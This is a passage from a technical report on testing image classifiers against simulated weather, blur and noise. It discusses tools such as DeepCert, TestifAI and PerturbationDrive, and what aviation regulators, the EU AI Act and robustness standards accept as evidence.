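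Applying the effects in the right order still leaves some errors. The original photograph contains noise from its camera, which the added blur smooths away. If the tester darkens a picture and then adds a fixed amount of noise, the test doesn't reflect the link between brightness and noise. pyBSM avoids some of these problems by calculating the optical effects in one chain. Haze and water droplets are separate functions, so a tester who combines them with a simulated camera has to choose the order and justify it.

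Testing one disturbance at a time also cannot show how disturbances combine. If fog alone lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 90%, and blur alone lowers it to 91%, adding the two losses predicts 86% for both together. The real figure might be 70%, because blur removes the outlines that the classifier relies on when fog has washed out the colours. Kitware acknowledges such interactions in sweeps over several settings.

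Testing every combination is impractical. Eight perturbations at five strengths take 40 runs if the tester applies them singly, 700 in pairs and 390,625 if all eight act together. The tester has to choose which combinations to run, and weather records or fleet data are a better basis for that choice than convenience. On a winter road, fog often occurs with low light but rarely with strong heat turbulence.

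### Simulated damage and real failures

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori and colleagues (2020) evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Models that did well on synthetically altered images often did little or no better on real images that differed from their training data. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped. These results are a serious reason to doubt general claims of robustness. However, the real images were mostly new photographs and video frames, not the same scenes in fog, so the study doesn't settle whether a careful simulation of fog predicts performance in real fog.

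Some work on weather is more encouraging. Von Bernuth and colleagues reconstructed road scenes in 3D, rendered snow and fog into them with physically based settings, and reported that object detection degraded much as it did in real weather. Their method used the distance to each object, unlike the haze sweep in Kitware's webinar.

*Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) presents PG-FM, an add-on for existing detectors that combine visible-light and thermal images. On artificially corrupted images from the FLIR data set, two versions of PG-FM scored 17.2 and 20.8 mAP points above the baseline detector. The experimenters then tested models trained on FLIR, without retraining, on real images from other data sets. On one of these, ATR-UMOD, which labels images by six recorded conditions, PG-FM beat the baseline in all six by 10.8 to 18.2 points. Its lead over a closer control version was smaller,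 at 4.7 to 7.3 points.

An improvement measured on simulated damage can therefore carry over to real images. This supports using such tests to choose between models, at least when the models are closely related. It gives weaker support for relying on the scores themselves, because the simulated and real results come from different data sets, and nobody matched the strength of the corruption to the conditions in the real images.

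A simulation can show correctly which of two models is better and still overstate the accuracy of both, which matters when a safety requirement sets a minimum accuracy. Suppose a classifier must recognise 90% of cars in fog of a stated density. Model A scores 93% in simulated fog and 84% in real fog, while model B scores 86% and 77%. The simulation correctly shows that A is better by seven percentage points, but A meets the requirement in simulated fog and fails it in real fog.

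To check simulated fog directly, a tester could photograph the same scenes in clear air and in fog, measure the visibility, add matching simulated fog to the clear pictures, and compare the classifier's errors on the real and simulated fog. Kitware's planned comparison of long-range images is close to this design. A simpler check compares only the images. *A-BDD* (2024), a collection of road pictures with artificial rain, fog, overcast skies and sun glare, uses measures such as FID, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two sets of images. These measures helped identify the more promising parts of the collection. Similar features make similar errors more likely, but a tester still has to run the classifier to confirm them.

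Human judgement is a less reliable substitute. In *Evaluating Generative Image Expansion for Long-Range Maritime Vision Tasks*, Nias and Aryal (2026) used image generators to make naval ships look distant and harder to see. They had people assess the results and deliberately did not measure how a model performed. People may find a picture convincing even if it contains traces of the generator that confuse a classifier, or lacks the fine noise that would confuse one.

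Generators could still fill gaps that optical models leave, such as shadows or unfamiliar angles. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) propose generating aerial scenes with controllable attributes to look for a detector's weaknesses. They describe this kind of diagnosis as unexplored for aerial images, so it is too early to treat the results as safety evidence.

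### Why test on synthetic images

Kitware argues that real images from the field are the best test but are expensive to collect and label correctly, because a company would need them for every relevant mixture of weather, light, distance and camera. With label-preserving perturbations, a company can reuse one labelled set for hundreds of tests.

Control is at least as strong a reason to perturb existing photographs rather than collect new ones. Photographs taken in fog differ from those taken in sunshine in many other ways, including the traffic and the time of day. A perturbation lets the tester compare each scene with itself, which also makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. With 1,000 separate photographs in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points, so the drop could well be chance. If the tester perturbs the same 1,000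 photographs, and the classifier loses 25 correct answers and gains 5, the standard error is about 0.5 points and the drop is clear.

Some conditions, such as a child crossing a road in thick fog, are too rare or dangerous to photograph in quantity. Others don't exist yet, as when a manufacturer wants to know whether a cheaper sensor would be good enough before ordering one. In these cases, a synthetic test may be the only test available.

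Kitware's *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, an article published alongside the webinar, attributes most failures to testing that did not reflect reality. That criticism also applies to a simulation with guessed settings. A sweep may therefore be most useful for deciding which real images to collect. If accuracy drops sharply between 0.0003 and 0.0005 radians of jitter, the manufacturer can mount the camera on a platform that vibrates at those angles and photograph a few hundred cars.

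## DeepCert, TestifAI and testing under operating conditions

An engineer who uses the Natural Robustness Toolkit still has to work out how thick the fog should be, which disturbances to combine with it, and whether a wrong answer would make a car behave dangerously. Other tools address each of these problems. DeepCert finds how strong a disturbance must be to change the classifier's answer for each image, TestifAI estimates results for untested combinations of disturbances, and PerturbationDrive feeds disturbed images to a simulated car.

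### From clear air to solid haze

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe each disturbance by a single number, ε, which runs from 0 for no change to 1 for the maximum. In Foolbox, ε limits how far a picture may move from the original. Here it is the strength of a named effect. For haze of colour C, each pixel value x becomes

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

In white haze, a black pixel turns mid-grey at ε = 0.5, and the whole picture is white at ε = 1. The formula makes the haze equally thick everywhere, which suits a close-up of one road sign better than a street scene. The right ε also depends on distance, so the tester has to know how far away the car must recognise the sign. Fog that removes half of a sign's contrast at 50 metres (ε = 0.5) removes three quarters of it at 100 metres (ε = 0.75).

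DeepCert also covers blur, which grows wider as ε rises, and contrast:

x′ = clip( (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), 0, 1 )

At ε = 0.5, this contrast perturbation turns every pixel darker than 0.25 black and every pixel lighter than 0.75 white. ImageNet-C's contrast corruption reduces contrast instead, so "contrast" results from the two tools are not comparable.

DeepCert uses a binary search to find the perturbation level ε at which the classifier's answer for an image changes. It checks that the classifier labels the original correctly, then tries ε = 0.5. If the label is still correct, it searches between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise between 0 and 0.5. Nine such tests narrow the interval to less than 0.002. Repeating this for every test image gives a curve of accuracy against ε.

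Paterson and colleagues tested the method on six networks, using 4,110 small images of seven kinds of German speed-limit sign. The most accurate network classified 98.8% of the clear images correctly and the second most accurate 98.4%, but the second did better once ε passed about 0.7. Among the simpler networks, the one that was best on clear signs was overtaken with even a little haze. On CIFAR-10, the networks that were best on clear images did worse than much simpler ones when the blur exceeded about 0.7. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between networks, although the sensor and the switching would then need safety evidence of their own.

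Haze appeared to have almost no effect on accuracy for one class of speed sign. The two best networks both assigned that class to a blank haze-coloured image, so their answers for those signs counted as correct even when the haze hid the sign completely.

### A proof on two neurons

Binary search assumes that once haze has made the answer wrong, more haze will not make it right again. Formal verification, which DeepCert does with a verifier called Marabou, does not need this assumption. The verifier treats ε as an unknown and uses algebra to look for any value in a given range that produces a wrong answer. If it proves that there is none, the answer stays right throughout the range.

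Take an invented picture with a single black pixel (x = 0) in white haze (C = 1), so that x′ = ε. The network has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone:

first neuron = max(0, 0.3 − x′)

second neuron = max(0, x′ − 0.4)

margin = first neuron + second neuron − 0.05

The answer is right as long as the margin is above zero. Each neuron is either on, with a positive output, or off. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the margin becomes a simple linear formula, so it can work through the cases one at a time:

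| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible ε | Margin | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Below 0.3 | 0.25 − ε | From 0.25 |
| Off | Off | 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.05 | Always |
| Off | On | Above 0.4 | ε − 0.45 | Up to 0.45 |
| On | On | None | – | Never |

The answer is therefore wrong for every ε from 0.25 to 0.45. If an engineer claims that it stays right up to ε = 0.2, the verifier proves the claim, because no case contains a wrong answer in that range. If the engineer extends the claim to 0.5, the verifier finds a counterexample, such as 0.35. Binary search would miss it because it would try 0.5, where the margin is 0.05 and the answer is right, then look only at thicker haze and find no errors.

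Something similar happened with a real CIFAR-10 image. The network began to misclassify it at ε = 0.0723, was correct again from 0.18, and became wrong again at 0.365. Binary search reported 0.365 because it found a correct answer at 0.25 and never tested thinner haze. On 30 speed signs, however, the search and the verifier agreed every time. A tester without a verifier could reduce the risk of missing an error by first testing at intervals of 0.05. That would have caught the error at 0.10, but could still miss a narrower range of errors.

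Marabou can also let every pixel vary independently and find the smallest such arbitrary change that alters a network's classification. For one speed sign, a change of 0.002, about half a grey level, made the first of two small networks misclassify the image, while the second withstood changes up to 0.006. But the first network tolerated haze up to 0.623, compared with 0.525 for the second. For another sign, both networks had the same limit of 0.002 for arbitrary changes, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other. A guarantee against small arbitrary changes, such as one from randomized smoothing, is therefore a poor guide to which network tolerates more haze.

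### Why proofs stay small

Two neurons give four cases, and each additional neuron doubles the number, so 20 neurons give about a million cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers avoid most of this work by ruling out cases early. If ε is at most 0.2 in the example, the first neuron must be on and the second off, which leaves one case. A wider range of haze or a larger network leaves more neurons undecided.

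Marabou works with linear constraints, which suit haze because it has only one unknown and each pixel changes in proportion to it. Blur is harder to verify because its pixel weights follow a bell curve whose width depends on ε. The published proofs cover only haze.

They also cover only the smallest networks in the study. These networks correctly classified 81.6% and 84.7% of clear speed-sign images, but only 49.1% and 47.5% of clear CIFAR-10 images, which is too inaccurate for use in a car. The DeepCert website provides the code, all the models and a version of Marabou with haze built in, so engineers can at least test how large a network that version can handle.

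Each proof starts from the pixel values of one picture and covers that picture at every strength of haze in the range, but another photograph of the same sign needs its own proof. If an engineer picked 30 photographs at random and proved all of them safe, up to 9.5% of all such photographs could still fail, at 95% confidence. The 30 speed signs are weaker evidence than that, because Paterson and colleagues used the first 30 correctly classified pictures from one class.

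### As far as people can see

Hu and colleagues propose that a classifier should recognise the object in an altered image if people still can. This addresses how much haze a classifier should have to withstand, which neither binary search nor proof settles. They use the proposal to set limits on visible damage, such as 0.84 for frost. They calculate the damage as 1 − VIF, where VIF is an existing measure of how much of a picture's visual information survives a change. Changes that are too faint to see, or that improve the picture, count as zero.

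Two requirements apply within the limit for each type of damage. The classifier must be at least as accurate on damaged pictures as on the originals, and it must keep its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal. A company can check the second requirement on unlabelled footage, but a classifier that is consistently wrong will pass it, as in ImageNet-P.

The experiment involved about 2,000 people and 80,000 judgements. Hu and colleagues estimate the viewing time at 1,000 seconds for each type of damage, compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set, though their estimate leaves out the time people took to respond. Even so, a car manufacturer could easily afford such an experiment for its own cameras.

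The range of corruption strengths tested can change which model looks best. CIFAR-10-C applies the ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-10 images at five fixed strengths. A network called RLAT ranked first of seven on the JPEG-compressed images in CIFAR-10-C, but fifth when Hu and colleagues tested the full range of compression that people tolerate and compared how much accuracy each network lost.

None of the 13 models they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. Part of the reason is the test itself. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a loss of 0.45 points. To allow for chance, Hu and colleagues add 1.645 times the uncertainty of that figure, which was 0.61 points, and require the total to be zero or less:

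0.45 + 1.645 × 0.61 = 1.45 points

With that much uncertainty, even a network that lost no accuracy would fail, and ResNet50 would have needed 100.53% accuracy on the noisy pictures to pass. A practical requirement would permit a small, stated loss, and ResNet50 would have passed with an allowance of 1.5 percentage points.

The first requirement is also too lenient in one respect, because it compares each classifier only with its own accuracy on the original pictures. In the paper's small example, ResNet50 correctly classifies one of three original pictures and two of six with altered brightness. It passes because its accuracy is one third in both cases. A safety requirement would also need a minimum accuracy.

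Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard a standard for machines, but they keep it to make the comparison fair and suggest that training on the full range of damage might help. A more serious objection is that human recognition has no fixed relation to safety. Drivers need the most help when fog hides a pedestrian, but the proposal sets no requirement for the classifier in those conditions. The viewers also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, while a driver may watch a car approach for several seconds and recognise it through much heavier damage.

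The proposal works best as a minimum. A manufacturer would find it hard to excuse a failure within the proposed range, and stricter requirements can then follow from the risk analysis. The published limits need checking before reuse, since the paper gives both 0.80 and 0.87 for brightness. The damage measure is designed for effects such as noise, blur and changes in lighting, so it can't be used to set a limit for a raindrop that covers half a sign.

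### Too many combinations to test

AI Verify's documentation lists 19 corruptions, which makes 95 single conditions at five levels each. The number of combinations rises quickly:

pairs = (19 × 18 / 2) × 5² = 4,275

triples = (19 × 18 × 17 / 6) × 5³ = 121,125

If the test set has 10,000 images and the classifier processes 1,000 a second, the single conditions take 16 minutes, the pairs about 12 hours and the triples two weeks. If the order of the corruptions matters, as it does for blur and noise, the number of pairs doubles and the number of triples rises sixfold. Leaving out combinations that make no sense, such as brightening and darkening the same picture, does not shorten the list much.

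*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) tests a classifier with at most two perturbations at once and predicts the results for larger combinations. With three perturbations, each either off or at one of five levels, there are 216 combinations. TestifAI runs 91 of them and predicts the 125 in which all three perturbations are active. With four perturbations, it runs 171 of 1,296.

The simplest way to predict accuracy under combined perturbations is to multiply the accuracies under each one. If a classifier is right on 90% of zoomed pictures, 80% of pictures with altered contrast and 70% of blurred ones, the product is 50.4%. This method works only if the perturbations act independently and the classifier makes no mistakes on clean pictures. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of clean pictures and two perturbations have no effect on it. The product is 64%, although the true figure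 is still 80%. The tester can correct for mistakes on clean pictures by dividing each result by the clean accuracy, multiplying the ratios, and multiplying the product by the clean accuracy.

Because perturbations often interact, TestifAI instead uses a random forest, which averages the predictions of 100 decision trees. Each tree groups the tested conditions by rules such as whether the blur is above level 3. It then predicts the accuracy under a new condition as the average accuracy in the matching group.

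Arif and colleagues checked the predictions on five tasks: handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, objects in driving scenes, German traffic signs and pairs of written questions. They ran every combination to get the true accuracies. The error in predicted overall robustness was below 7%, and the method needed 60–80% fewer classifications than full testing. Part of the saving came from stopping a test once its result had settled.

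The predictions were less reliable in harsh conditions. TestifAI had taken no measurements where all three perturbations were at level 3 or above, and there the error in average accuracy reached 10.9 points. Errors were also larger and more variable for traffic signs and handwritten digits than for the other tasks. More than 90% of the 216 estimates came within 10 points of the true accuracy, but the forest had trained on 91 of those results. If its estimates for those 91 were all within 10 points, as many as 21 of the 125 estimates for results it had not seen, or 17%, could have missed by more than 10 points.

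### Predicted and measured results

A measured result records what the classifier did with particular pictures, so an auditor can repeat the test, inspect the failures and calculate how much chance could have affected the score. A predicted result provides no failed pictures to inspect, and it also depends on the assumption that three disturbances together have no effects beyond those seen when testing them in pairs. If a requirement sets a minimum of 80% and TestifAI predicts 85% with an error of 10.9 points, the true figure could be about 74%.

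The forest is also likely to overestimate accuracy under severe conditions, which is the dangerous kind of error. Its predictions are averages of the accuracies in its training data, so they cannot be lower than the worst of these. If accuracy is 50% under the worst pair of disturbances and 30% under all three together, the forest will still predict at least 50% for all three. Arif and colleagues recommend measuring some three-way combinations when the tester suspects such an interaction. They describe the overall score as an empirical summary, not a robustness certificate.

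That score also weights every combination in the chosen region equally, though some occur far more often than others in real conditions. TestifAI lets users ask about a particular region, such as strong blur with moderate brightness, which helps if they know their operating conditions. In an audit, it may be most useful for choosing which combinations to measure. A low prediction is a good reason to run the real test, but if a failure could injure someone, skipping the test because of a high prediction is hard to justify.

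Combining perturbations can also make pictures unrecognisable. Arif and colleagues estimate this with KID, which measures how much a set of altered pictures differs from the originals. In driving scenes, pictures with a score up to about 0.06 generally looked valid to them. On CIFAR-10, however, one altered picture could be recognisable and another with the same score not, so someone still has to check the pictures by eye.

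*TESTNAV*, a second tool from the same team (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), instead searches for combinations of perturbations that cause many errors while changing the pictures as little as possible. The team tested an image classifier with a clean accuracy of 86.7% on 10,000 small photographs, using speckle noise, frosted glass blur, brightness and pixelation. Each perturbation had six settings, including off, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

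A combination counts as one of the best if no other does at least as well on both goals and better on one. TESTNAV starts by running 110 random combinations, then creates new ones by mixing and slightly altering the most promising. It repeats this until it reaches a set number of tries. Arif and colleagues also ran all 1,296 combinations to find the true best ones, and 27 qualified. Testing only single perturbations would have missed most of them, since 18 of the 27 involved more than one perturbation when similarity was measured picture by picture, and 23 did with KID.

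In tests on images, text and computer code, TESTNAV found all the best combinations up to 2.15 times faster than rival search methods. However, it had to try between 464 and 1,157 of the 1,296 combinations (35.8% to 89.3%), so in the worst case it saved only about a tenth of the work. The team also tuned the search on the same four benchmarks they used to evaluate it, so the results may overstate its performance. In real use, a tester could not know that the search had found all the best combinations without running the full set.

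TESTNAV measures every failure it reports, so each is stronger evidence of a weakness than a TestifAI prediction. TESTNAV cannot provide a failure rate on the road, because its search is designed to favour damaging combinations.

### From a bad picture to a bad drive

A wrong answer on one video frame may do no harm if the next frame corrects it. A 100-second drive at 20 frames a second has 2,000 frames. If a network gets 5% of them wrong at random, most mistakes last a twentieth of a second. If another network makes its 100 mistakes in a row on one bend, the car steers wrongly for five seconds. A test on stored pictures would give both networks the same score.

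Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, tested how image perturbations affect the driving itself. Their library, PerturbationDrive, alters each camera image while a simulated car is moving. They collected 38 kinds of perturbation from the literature and kept 32. Most of those they dropped could make the scene invalid, for example by turning the road upside down. They dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, while the faster simulator produced a new frame every 33.3 milliseconds, so the delay alone could have made the car crash.

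They chose five strengths for each perturbation by eye, with the highest just below the point at which they could no longer understand the scene. This cutoff is an informal version of the human limit that Hu and colleagues measured.

The driving network was DAVE-2, which turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. It drove ten roads at each of the five perturbation strengths in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, for a total of 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. It completed every road when there were no perturbations. Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel as road, vehicle and so on, on stored images from a simulated street. They scored it by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area the two regions cover, then averaging over the types of object.

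| Perturbation | SegFormer score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise lowered SegFormer's score by more than a third but caused only 2 failures in 100 drives with DAVE-2. Snow barely affected SegFormer's score, but the DAVE-2 car left the road in 35 of 50 drives in the Udacity simulator. The comparison is loose because the two networks are different and perform different tasks. It does not establish how a car that relied on SegFormer would drive in snow.

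The two simulators allow a closer comparison because both used DAVE-2, although the researchers trained it separately for each. Snow was disastrous in Udacity but nearly harmless in Donkey Car, while changes in contrast did much more harm in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the larger number of failures in Udacity is probably due to how the cars move. Udacity simulates wheel grip, while Donkey Car uses a simpler model of motion. A manufacturer would therefore have to show that its simulator handles like the real car before using such results as safety evidence.

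The share of completed drives also combines failures of very different severity. In Donkey Car, DAVE-2 completed 46% of drives with increased colour saturation and the same share with phase scrambling, which jumbles the picture's wave patterns. With high saturation, all 27 failures happened because the car took more than 200 seconds, whereas with phase scrambling it left the road 21 times. A safety requirement should count these two kinds of failure separately, although a slow car can also be a hazard.

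A test that checks only whether the car completes its drive can miss unsafe driving. With Poisson noise, DAVE-2 completed every drive in the Udacity simulator, but the average time fell from 97 seconds to 50, so the car was going almost twice as fast.

Lambertenghi and colleagues then trained DAVE-2 further on perturbed images and tested it in Udacity's simulated weather. The share of completed drives rose from 14% to 57% in fog and from 35% to 78% in snow, although the steering became less steady in most conditions. The largest reported gain was in the dark, from 5% to 85%, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the paper lists seven failures before the extra training and its other percentages fit a total of 14 roads. None of these tests used real weather or a real car.

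All of these tools start from a list of disturbances, and the engineer has to connect the results to a requirement afterwards. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the requirement. One example is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The method takes images in which the system obeys this rule and uses an image generator to change details that should not matter, such as the other vehicle's colour. Changing it to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, which adding fog or noise would not have revealed. The method assumes that the generator does not change the relevant parts of the scene, so a tester would have to check that the recoloured vehicle is still in the same lane and within 10 metres.

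## What regulators, standards and audit researchers accept as evidence

An engineer who has measured how a classifier performs under fog, blur or attack still has to use the results to convince someone else, usually a certifying authority, a test laboratory or an independent auditor. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study that compares the main ways of testing robustness.

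### Three kinds of method, compared for aviation

EASA wanted the study, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), to identify concrete ways for companies to meet the agency's guidance on machine learning. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software firm Numalis worked on it for two years and finished in May 2024. They used three aviation examples: transcribing air traffic control speech, keeping drones clear of other aircraft, and finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft.

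The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* divides the methods for assessing robustness into three groups. Statistical methods run the model on a chosen set of test data and calculate scores. Formal methods prove a property of the model mathematically, as DeepCert does for haze. Empirical methods depend at least partly on human judgement, and include field trials, benchmarks and having experts mark the model's answers afterwards. The consortium rated each group:

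| What the test has to assess | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the training algorithm | Unsuitable | Suitable | Unsuitable, as the algorithm is probably too large |
| Stability of the trained model | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Stability of the model as installed in the product | Possible, with limited trust | Suitable | Suitable |
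| Bias and variance | Not well suited | Suitable | Not well suited |
| Robustness in extreme cases | For very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | Possible alongside statistical methods |
| Relevance | Expert judgement | Unsuitable | Suitable alongside empirical methods |
| Reachability | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| Large systems | Needs people | Feasible by sampling | Feasible, but only locally |

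Stability here means consistent behaviour on regular inputs. Relevance concerns which parts of an input the model's answer depends on. Reachability concerns whether the system can end up in a particular state, such as a drone flying too close to another aircraft.

The consortium labels the table an "a priori assessment", so the ratings are expert opinion, not experimental results. The accompanying text describes empirical methods as moderately suitable for every property, but the table rates them unsuitable for two. Numalis sells formal verification software, so it has an interest in how formal methods are rated, although the table clearly shows their limits.

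Perturbation toolboxes can fall into two of these groups, depending on how the tester uses them. Running a classifier on the standard ImageNet-C pictures is benchmarking. The consortium calls this a first step in building confidence, and it suggests empirical methods in general for applications of low criticality. The tester gets much better evidence by applying the same blur code to pictures from the product's own camera, at strengths that match its operating conditions. This is close to what the consortium calls corpus amplification, which expands a statistical test set under the control of the operational design domain.

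EASA's guidance uses "stability" for behaviour on regular inputs and "robustness" for behaviour on adverse ones, while the international AI standards use "robustness" for both. An auditor who reads that a classifier is robust therefore has to check which inputs the claim covers.

### Local results and how to combine them

According to the MLEAP Consortium, most robustness properties that current technology can verify are local. A local property holds around particular inputs, such as one photograph of a road sign at every strength of haze up to 0.4, whereas a global property would hold for every picture the camera might take. The consortium makes an exception for some systems with few inputs. Its drone example works from a small table of numbers, while even a small colour photograph contains more than 100,000 values.

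The consortium concludes that any meaningful evaluation would benefit from combining methods, to cover as many inputs as possible while remaining practical. An invented example shows how the methods complement each other. An engineer tests 3,000 randomly chosen road pictures at haze strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.1% of such pictures fail at either strength, but the test doesn't cover strengths in between, such as 0.3. A formal proof can cover the whole range from 0 to 0.4, though only for one picture at a time and a small network. Both results are misleading if the haze formula is unrealistic, and the best way to check the formula is a field trial in real fog.

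Many software libraries calculate scores for statistical tests, but few help with the harder problem of assembling the right test set. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, then tried published methods and commercial tools for checking this. None of the tools isolated even some of those factors, and all the results needed careful expert analysis. A company therefore cannot yet rely on a program to measure how well its test images cover its operating conditions.

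For images, the consortium also divides coverage into five levels: changes to pixels, domains, objects, scenes and scenarios. On a road, examples might be sensor noise, a foggy region, an unfamiliar vehicle, a sofa in the fast lane, and a cyclist swerving around a parked van. Noise and blur functions change pixels, and fog and snow functions imitate part of a change of domain. A company could run all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions and still have no result for unfamiliar objects, scenes or scenarios.

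A system can also meet an accuracy target despite gaps in what it detects. The aircraft inspection example had a goal of 95% accuracy in finding damage, and the consortium points out that the distribution of the remaining 5% of errors matters. If 1,000 damaged spots consist of 940 dents and 60 lightning strikes, a system could find every dent, miss 50 of the strikes and still reach 95%.

### What EASA has proposed

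MLEAP's findings are not EASA policy. The final report carries a disclaimer that it expresses its authors' views and should not be taken as a legal commitment by the agency. However, EASA used preliminary results from the project in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024.

EASA opened a public consultation on a set of proposed AI trustworthiness rules on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal includes "acceptable means of compliance", which are methods EASA would accept for meeting a rule. Applicants may normally propose a different method if they can justify it. EASA presents the proposal as its response to the high-risk requirements in the EU's AI Act.

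Under EASA's proposal, the amount of evidence required depends on how much authority the AI has and how much it affects safety, as the agency explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Software that marks possible dents for a human inspector would presumably need less evidence than software that clears an aircraft to fly. A second proposal will connect these general rules to existing aviation regulations. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had ended in March and that EASA's responses were still pending. Until EASA adopts final rules, a company can use the proposal to plan its evidence, but the details may change.

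In a paper for a 2026 regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Robustness testing is one part of that evidence, alongside defined requirements, verification, performance monitoring and control over system versions. EASA adds that the paper's themes are most useful when considered together, not as separate checklists.

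This declared domain, called the operational design domain, is a key part of the developer's argument and guides how the data for developing the model are selected and prepared, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). A fog test therefore belongs in the argument only if the developer has stated how much fog the system must handle. If the domain excludes fog, the developer would still have to show how the aircraft or its crew will notice it.

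### The AI Act sets a duty without a number

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently. Owotogbe and colleagues note that providers that breach their duties risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The article lists problems that a system should withstand, including errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, tampering with training data, and inputs an attacker designed to cause a mistake. It mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness. It gives no metric, list of perturbations or minimum score, and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

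A toolbox can produce evidence relevant to Article 15, but no result from it automatically satisfies the article. Corruption tests are relevant to faults in the classifier's environment, and Foolbox and ART are relevant to inputs designed to cause errors. A provider whose classifier recognises 88% of objects in fog still has to use a risk analysis to explain why 88% is appropriate for that use.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy and robustness against which the provider tested the system, along with known circumstances that could affect those levels. A buyer can then ask which perturbations and strengths the provider used in those tests.

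The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date is for uses listed in the Act, such as certain biometric systems, and the 2028 date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. Other new rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026).

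The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but the EU must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposal does this for aviation. The maker of a driver-assistance camera would therefore look first to the vehicle approval rules.

Harmonised standards could supply some of the missing detail for systems that Article 15 covers directly. Once the Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it is presumed under the Act to meet the requirements that the standard covers. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies writing these standards at the Commission's request, missed their original 2025 deadline. The first AI Act draft they opened to public comment, in October 2025, covered quality management. Accuracy and robustness have a separate draft, prEN 18229-2, and a company should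 confirm that the Commission has listed the final version before relying on it.

The AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best-known American counterpart to the AI Act, is voluntary. Owotogbe and colleagues observe that neither document is a working procedure for auditing robustness.

### Standards that describe a test

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods, the same three groups that MLEAP compares. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements. Part 2, a full standard from 2023, covers formal methods. It describes properties an engineer might want to prove, including stability, relevance and reachability, and how to check them.

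ISO and IEC were still preparing Part 3, on statistical methods, in 2025. It could become the most useful part for users of perturbation toolboxes, because most of these tools run a model on altered images and calculate a score. Until it appears, the series consists of an overview and a detailed guide to a kind of proof that rarely works for large networks.

IEEE 3129-2023 is closer to what the toolboxes do. It specifies tests and indicators for image recognition services under ordinary interference and adversarial attacks. A laboratory that follows it has a documented procedure that another laboratory can repeat.

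A classifier can be tested exactly as a standard prescribes and still fail a safety requirement. Suppose the requirement is to recognise 90% of cars in heavy fog, and the classifier recognises 62%. The laboratory can still truthfully report that the test conformed to the standard. Even a score of 95% would be inconclusive if the fog in the test was thinner than the fog on the vehicle's route. A buyer who sees "tested to IEEE 3129" in a brochure therefore needs the scores and the test settings to judge whether the classifier meets the requirement.

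The same caution applies when a company cites ISO/IEC 24029-2, because a proof can conform to the standard and still cover only image changes far smaller than those caused by fog.

### Confidence in the tool itself

Safety engineers also ask whether they can trust the software that produced a result. A program that generates part of a product's code can introduce a fault. A test program can't, because it doesn't change the product, but it can hide an existing fault. For example, a fog function might have a bug that makes it return the original picture at severities 4 and 5. The classifier would then score 95% at both levels, and the company would conclude that heavy fog is harmless.

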